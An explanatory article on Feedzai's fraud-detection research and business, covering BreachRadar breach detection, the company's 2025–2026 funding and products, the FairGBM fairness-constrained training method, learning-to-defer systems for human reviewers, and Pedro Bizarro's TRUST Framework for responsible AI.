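Suppose 5 of the 10 cards used at a kiosk later suffer fraud, as do 200 of the 600 used at a supermarket. If each place gets all the blame for its defrauded cards, the kiosk scores 5.2/25.2, or 21%, and the supermarket scores 200.2/615.2, or 33%. The supermarket ranks higher despite its lower percentage of victims because there is much more evidence against it. If a stolen card had been used at both, the supermarket would then get 61% of the blame.

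Nobody knew where thieves had stolen most of the real cards, so the team inserted artificial thefts into real records. In one test, every fraud had a source in the data, and 10% of the cards used at a compromised place were defrauded. BreachRadar found over 90% of the compromised places, and over 90% of the places it flagged were compromised. The team then doubled the number of defrauded cards by adding random ones with no common source. With these added, BreachRadar found about 75% of the compromised places, and 50% of the places it flagged were compromised. The second result is probably closer to what a bank would see, because criminals also get card details in ways that leave no shared location.

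BreachRadar also detected several real breaches that had been in the news, including one at the supermarket chain Schnucks that exposed 2.4 million cards. The team calculated that replacing every card used at a suspicious place would have saved over $2 million in six weeks, after subtracting $10 for each replacement. Only 17% of those cards would otherwise have been used for fraud, so the rest would have been replaced unnecessarily.

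Feedzai did not mention Railgun or BreachRadar when it announced its October 2025 funding or its two main product launches in the first half of 2026. Both systems may still be used in current products under other names, but the papers show only what they could do when the researchers tested them.

### Funding, scale and products in 2025–2026

Feedzai's research spending grew quickly before the Railgun papers. According to Diário da República, the company spent €462,190 on research and development in 2016 and planned to spend about €5.1 million in 2020. A contract covered an €11.6 million project to build a common platform for detecting fraud in banks and insurance companies, and Feedzai expected to add at least 27 people with doctorates.

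Private investors provided much larger sums. CMU Portugal reported the 2015 round in *Feedzai Awards Best Technology Graduate Students* (2016) and later gave the figure for 2017. The company itself announced the latest round (Feedzai, 2025).

| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | over $17 million | not given |
| 2017 | $50 million | not given |
| 2021 | $200 million | over $1 billion |
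| October 2025 | about $75 million | over $2 billion |

A valuation reflects what investors expect, and Ribeiro (2023), in *The Potential of Unicorns*, noted that Feedzai still had periods of losses.

International Finance's *Start-up of the Week* values Feedzai's digital euro contract at €237.3 million, with the accountancy firm PwC as a subcontractor. The contract is a framework agreement, which usually sets terms for future orders, so the figure is probably a maximum and not guaranteed revenue.

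SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Feedzai handled 70 billion events and $8 trillion in payments a year. Those figures are much more plausible for a company of its size than the "more than 70 billion in annualized payment volume" claimed in Feedzai's October 2025 announcement. By March 2026 Feedzai was reporting 120 billion events and $9 trillion. The number of events had risen by 71% but the value of payments by only about 13%, perhaps because the company had begun to count more activity that moves no money, such as account openings. An annual total of 120 billion events averages about 3,800 per second, far below the load in the largest Railgun test, although traffic would be higher at busy times.

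Bizarro was the scientific spokesman for the March 2026 launch of RiskFM, which Feedzai (2026) described as a foundation model for financial data. The large model is trained on many institutions' records so that Feedzai does not have to build a separate one for each bank. Bizarro explained why methods from language models don't transfer easily: "Next transactions are far less predictable than the next word in a sentence." Feedzai says RiskFM matches a custom-built model when trained on one customer's data and does better when trained on data from several. The company gave no accuracy figures and was still testing the model with early customers.

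Feedzai IQ Score, the ready-made score that followed in June, needs as few as 15 data fields for some payments. Feedzai advertises a fourfold gain in detection, but it measured that gain against traditional rules, so a bank that already uses machine learning should expect a smaller improvement.

Feedzai's newest products deal with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In September 2026 the company introduced Farol, an agent that helps fraud analysts investigate cases. Two months later, Feedzai's *Your Next Bank Customer Might Not Be Human* (2026) announced tools to help banks recognise when an AI agent, rather than a person, is trying to use an account.

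## Research and public views on fair and responsible AI

Teams in Bizarro's research department at Feedzai develop the methods he presents in public. André Cruz is first author of the FairGBM paper, Jean Alves of the 2024 paper on sharing cases between a model and human reviewers, and Vasco Pearson of its 2026 successor. Bizarro is listed last on all three. Pedro Saleiro co-wrote 11 of the 14 papers that ML Anthology lists under Bizarro's name, including every one on fairness or explaining a model's decisions.

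### How FairGBM works

Banks often score applications with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts records by applying a series of simple tests. Gradient boosting builds many small trees one after another, fits each to the errors of the earlier trees, and adds their outputs to get a score. Ordinary training optimizes only for accurate predictions, so the model may block honest customers in one age group far more often than in another.

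Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) added a fairness rule to model training in *FairGBM*, and presented the method at a machine-learning conference in 2023. In their main test, the rule required equal false-positive rates for applicants under 50 and those aged 50 or over, meaning that a bank should wrongly reject the same share of honest applicants in each group.

Such a rule is hard to build into gradient boosting, which relies on slopes, or how much a slight change in someone's score would change the quantity to be improved. A false-positive rate is based on a count, so it changes only when a score crosses the threshold for blocking. Suppose the threshold is 50% and an honest applicant's estimated probability of fraud falls from 90% to 80%. The bank still blocks the application, and the rate stays the same. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to adjust the scores.

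The team replaced the count with a smooth curve. An honest applicant whose score is f, the logarithm of the estimated odds of fraud, adds log(1 + eᶠ) to the group's substitute rate. The slope of this curve equals the estimated probability of fraud, so it is 0.9 for an honest applicant rated at 90% and 0.02 for one rated at 2%. Training therefore concentrates on the honest applicants with the highest estimated probabilities of fraud.

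FairGBM then tries to minimise

L(f) + Σ λ_g × (R̃_max − R̃_g),

where L is the ordinary prediction error, R̃_g is the substitute rate for group g, R̃_max is the highest such rate in any group, and λ_g is a penalty on the gap between them. Training goes as follows:

1. The program gives everyone the same score and sets all penalties to zero.
2. It calculates the slope of the whole expression for each person, and separately counts the real false positives in each group.
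3. It fits a small tree to the slopes and adds part of that tree's output to the model.
4. It raises each group's penalty in proportion to the real gap between that group's rate and the highest one.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has built the planned number of trees.

Updating the model requires slopes, so the program uses the smooth rates for that step. It uses the real counts to update the penalties, which doesn't require slopes. If it used the smooth rates for both, it could equalise those rates while the real ones still differed.

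In an invented example, a bank has 10,000 honest applicants in each of two age groups and wrongly blocks 200 of the younger ones (2%) and 600 of the older ones (6%), a gap of 0.04. If the program multiplies gaps by 5, the penalty attached to the younger group rises from 0 to 0.2. The next tree can reduce the total by lowering the scores of honest older applicants and by raising those of honest younger ones. Suppose the rates move to 2.5% and 5.4%. The gap of 0.029 adds another 0.145 to the penalty, which keeps growing, and training might end with rates of 3.9% and 4.1%.

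The bank would then block 390 younger and 410 older applicants who are honest. The total is still 800, but 190 of the errors have moved from the older group to the younger one. The method penalises the difference between the groups, so it can make things worse for the group that was better off, and only the prediction error L limits this.

### What fairness cost in the tests

The main test used private data from more than 500,000 real online applications for an account at a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. Cruz and colleagues trained models on the first six months of applications, chose among them using the seventh month and tested on the eighth. The bank allowed a model to wrongly block at most 5% of honest applicants.

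They compared FairGBM with LightGBM, the widely used Microsoft program they had built it on. They trained 100 models with each, then selected the best by a weighted average of fraud caught and fairness. The fairness score is presumably the lower false-positive rate as a percentage of the higher one, so the invented bank would score 33% before training and 95% after.

| Weight given to catching fraud | LightGBM: fraud caught | LightGBM: fairness | FairGBM: fraud caught | FairGBM: fairness |
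|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.8% | 78.4% | 64.7% | 90.1% |
| 75% | 61.1% | 66.6% | 65.9% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 66.6% | 80.2% |

FairGBM does better than LightGBM on both measures in the first two rows, but those rows overstate its advantage. LightGBM does not optimize for fairness, so the selection could improve its fairness score only by picking models that caught less fraud. The last row is closer to the choice facing a bank that currently cares only about catching fraud. If that bank switched to FairGBM, it would miss 7 more of every 1,000 frauds, a difference too small to be statistically significant, and would more than double its fairness score. With the fairer 90.1% version, it would miss 26 more of every 1,000 than with LightGBM at its best.

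The team also used five public datasets drawn from a 2018 US census survey. The main one covered 1.6 million people, and the models had to predict who earned over $50,000 without overlooking high earners of one gender more often than the other. With the same 95% weight on performance, FairGBM was 81.8% accurate and scored 98.5% for fairness, compared with 82.0% and 70.8% for LightGBM.

Training the 100 models took a little over twice as long as with LightGBM, at 3.5 hours compared with 1.4 on the bank data and 9.9 hours compared with 4.6 on the income data. The strongest rival fairness method needed 99.4 hours for the income data and could not work under the bank's 5% limit. Another rival reached 98% fairness on the bank data but caught less than a quarter of the fraud.

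Making the model fairer reduced its performance only slightly, at least for one bank, one month of test data and one way of dividing people by age. The mathematical guarantee applies to a version that randomly chooses how many of its trees to use for each applicant, so two identical applicants could get different answers. Cruz and colleagues found that using all the trees every time gave similar results, but that version lacks the guarantee.

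### Sharing cases with human reviewers

Banks also send many suspicious cases to human reviewers, who can check only a limited number each day. Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases a model handles and which go to reviewers. Earlier methods generally ignored the reviewers' workload. Most also needed every reviewer's opinion on every past case, which banks almost never have because usually only one person checks each case.

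Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tackled both problems with a three-part system. One model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent. A second estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly, and can learn this from a single past decision per case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding any reviewer's limit. The team can weight the training so that a missed fraud counts for more than a wrongly rejected customer.

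Assigning the whole batch together matters when good reviewers are scarce. Suppose Ana and Rui can each take one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of judging the first case correctly and a 90% chance on the second. Rui's chances are 90% and 60%. A system that assigns the cases one at a time gives the first to Ana and the second to Rui, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the two cases raises this to 1.80.

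The study used a public dataset of one million synthetic account applications, which Feedzai researchers and colleagues had modelled on anonymised real ones and released in 2022. The nine reviewers were also simulated. Each had a different tendency to make mistakes, depending on the details of the application and the score from the model that had flagged it.

Alves and colleagues tried six scenarios, with two rates of flagging and three assumptions about the relative cost of errors. In the middle assumption, missing a fraud was about 17.5 times as costly as rejecting an honest applicant. These were the costs per 100 flagged applications, counting each missed fraud as 1:

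| Who decides | Fewer applications flagged | More applications flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Model and reviewers, cases shared at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| New method | 3.40 | 3.19 |

The new method beat the earlier one in five of the six scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. Alves and colleagues reported an average saving of 8.4%, apparently compared with the earlier method. Much of the improvement over the model alone came simply from involving reviewers, since sharing cases at random achieved about half of it or more.

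Real reviewers could be much harder to predict, because their mistakes may depend on tiredness or on a phone call with the customer, neither of which would appear in the application data. The team had also built every simulated reviewer to do better, on average, than rejecting everything flagged.

Alves and colleagues warned that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise and their employer may think they have got worse. They suggested giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so their performance can be compared fairly. The method has no fairness rule for customers, which the team left for later work.

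Its successor, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem that fraudsters change their methods, so a system may be wrong about which cases it understands. The paper argues that a system should switch between ways of assigning cases according to how uncertain it is. Pearson and colleagues developed two methods for this and reported that both outperformed the leading alternatives in fraud detection and improved calibration. When a well-calibrated system makes predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

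The work shares its name with a master's thesis that Mário Figueiredo and Jacopo Bono supervised at Instituto Superior Técnico. Pearson (2024) named generative and conformal models in the subtitle of *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, and these are probably the basis of the two methods. A generative model learns what normal data look like, which can help it recognise an unfamiliar case. A conformal method gives a set of possible answers, with a larger set when uncertainty is higher.

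### From a Hippocratic oath to the TRUST Framework

Bizarro discussed the ethics of AI well before Feedzai published its principles. Cocheo interviewed him after a session at the Money 20/20 conference for *Is AI ethical?*, an article in the trade magazine Banking Exchange. The article is undated, but a copy existed by April 2024, and Bizarro's comment that the public was only beginning to notice AI suggests that he spoke before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

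Bizarro told Cocheo that engineers often know the flaws in what they build but keep quiet "because they don't think anybody cares". He wanted developers to take something like a doctor's Hippocratic oath and wanted accountability when AI does harm, which he compared to penalties for medical malpractice. He went no further on regulation in these interviews and talks, and did not propose a particular law.

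Bizarro also said, "We don't want models to make decisions based on what you are." He thought decisions should depend on people's behaviour, not their age or gender. A bank can follow this principle and still use age to train and check a model, provided it leaves age out of individual decisions. FairGBM, for example, needs applicants' ages during training to compare age groups. In a later keynote, Bizarro said explicitly that deleting such information makes bias worse, because nobody can then measure it.

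The TRUST Framework followed in March 2025, when Bizarro unveiled it at the HumanX technology conference. Its letters stood for five principles:

- Transparent: people can understand the system's decisions and know when they are dealing with AI.
- Robust: the system keeps working when conditions change.
- Unbiased: it treats people fairly, and its makers check this regularly.
- Safe and Secure: it protects data and resists attacks.
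- Tested: its makers test it at every stage.

Feedzai (2025) aimed the framework at companies building generative AI and was open about its commercial motive, promising to turn "ethical imperatives into competitive advantages". Bizarro called responsible design "the right thing to do" and a way to stand out as AI was becoming a commodity. As a co-founder of Feedzai, he benefits if banks choose suppliers on trust as well as price.

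Two months later, in *The Future of AI and Trust*, Bizarro (2025) compared AI to a car, whose designers have to think about seatbelts and airbags as well as horsepower. He argued that adding safety features afterwards is often harder and more expensive. He also wrote that AI could be both effective and trustworthy "with minimal trade-off", which fits the FairGBM results.

### The keynote and the limits of the fairness claim

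In the slides for his keynote at the Responsible AI Forum 2025, *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework*, Bizarro (2025) presented the need to choose between fairness and performance as an old assumption that no longer holds. By then the U in TRUST stood for "Universal", which added access for people with disabilities and for speakers of different languages. He also advised companies to ask first whether they need AI at all, or whether a simpler approach led by people would do.

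The framework now came with 25 questions, such as whether a company conducts regular bias audits. The questions are useful, but they don't set a standard to meet, so a company could answer yes to that one even if its audits found serious bias. Bizarro listed three yearly independent audits for Feedzai, all on security. For fairness, he listed the company's own tools and methods.

One of his examples was awkward for the principle of transparency. Feedzai researchers had given real fraud analysts different amounts of information and measured their decisions. Analysts who saw explanations of the model's score were faster but less accurate than those who saw only the transaction data. Bizarro deserves credit for including this result, which supports his argument for testing with real users. It is also a reason to be cautious about the deferral studies, which used simulated reviewers.

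Bizarro also qualified the fairness claim in the keynote, saying that a system can't optimise several measures of fairness at once when the groups have different underlying rates, and that developers must choose one.

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 applicants, with 100 fraudsters in group A and 200 in group B. If a model catches 65% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 5% of honest applicants in each group, it would be perfectly fair under FairGBM's rule for the bank data.

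| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters blocked | 65 | 130 |
| Honest applicants blocked | 495 | 490 |
| Honest share of everyone blocked | 88% | 79% |

A blocked person in group A is more likely to be innocent than a blocked person in group B. Someone who cares most about the people the bank has blocked could reasonably call this unfair. Unless its model never blocked an innocent person, the bank could equalise the share of blocked people who are innocent only by giving up equal false-positive rates or equal detection of fraud. Better training can't remove this conflict, because it follows from the groups' different fraud rates.

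The difference matters for FairGBM's main test because Cruz and colleagues found a clear relationship between age and fraud in the bank's data. Their results therefore show that FairGBM can equalise one kind of error with little loss of performance, but not that the same model would be fair by other measures.

Bizarro returned to the subject in June 2026 on the podcast Banking Reinvented. According to the host's summary, Backbase's *How fragmented banking systems became fraud's best weapon, with Feedzai's Pedro Bizarro* (2026), he argues that safety, fairness and accuracy are engineering decisions to make at the start of a project, but that companies often treat them as compliance checks at the end. He is also quoted there as saying that the industry was wrong to make him choose between fairness and good decisions, though the wording may be the host's.

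FairGBM supports the first point well, since including fairness in training gave a much better balance between fairness and performance than training LightGBM and selecting for fairness afterwards. The second is too strong, because the fairest version still caught slightly less fraud. The summary describes FairGBM as fair across "age and gender", but the paper's bank test covered only age, and its gender tests used census data. Engineers can reduce the performance lost in meeting a fairness rule, but someone still has to decide which errors matter most and which groups to compare.
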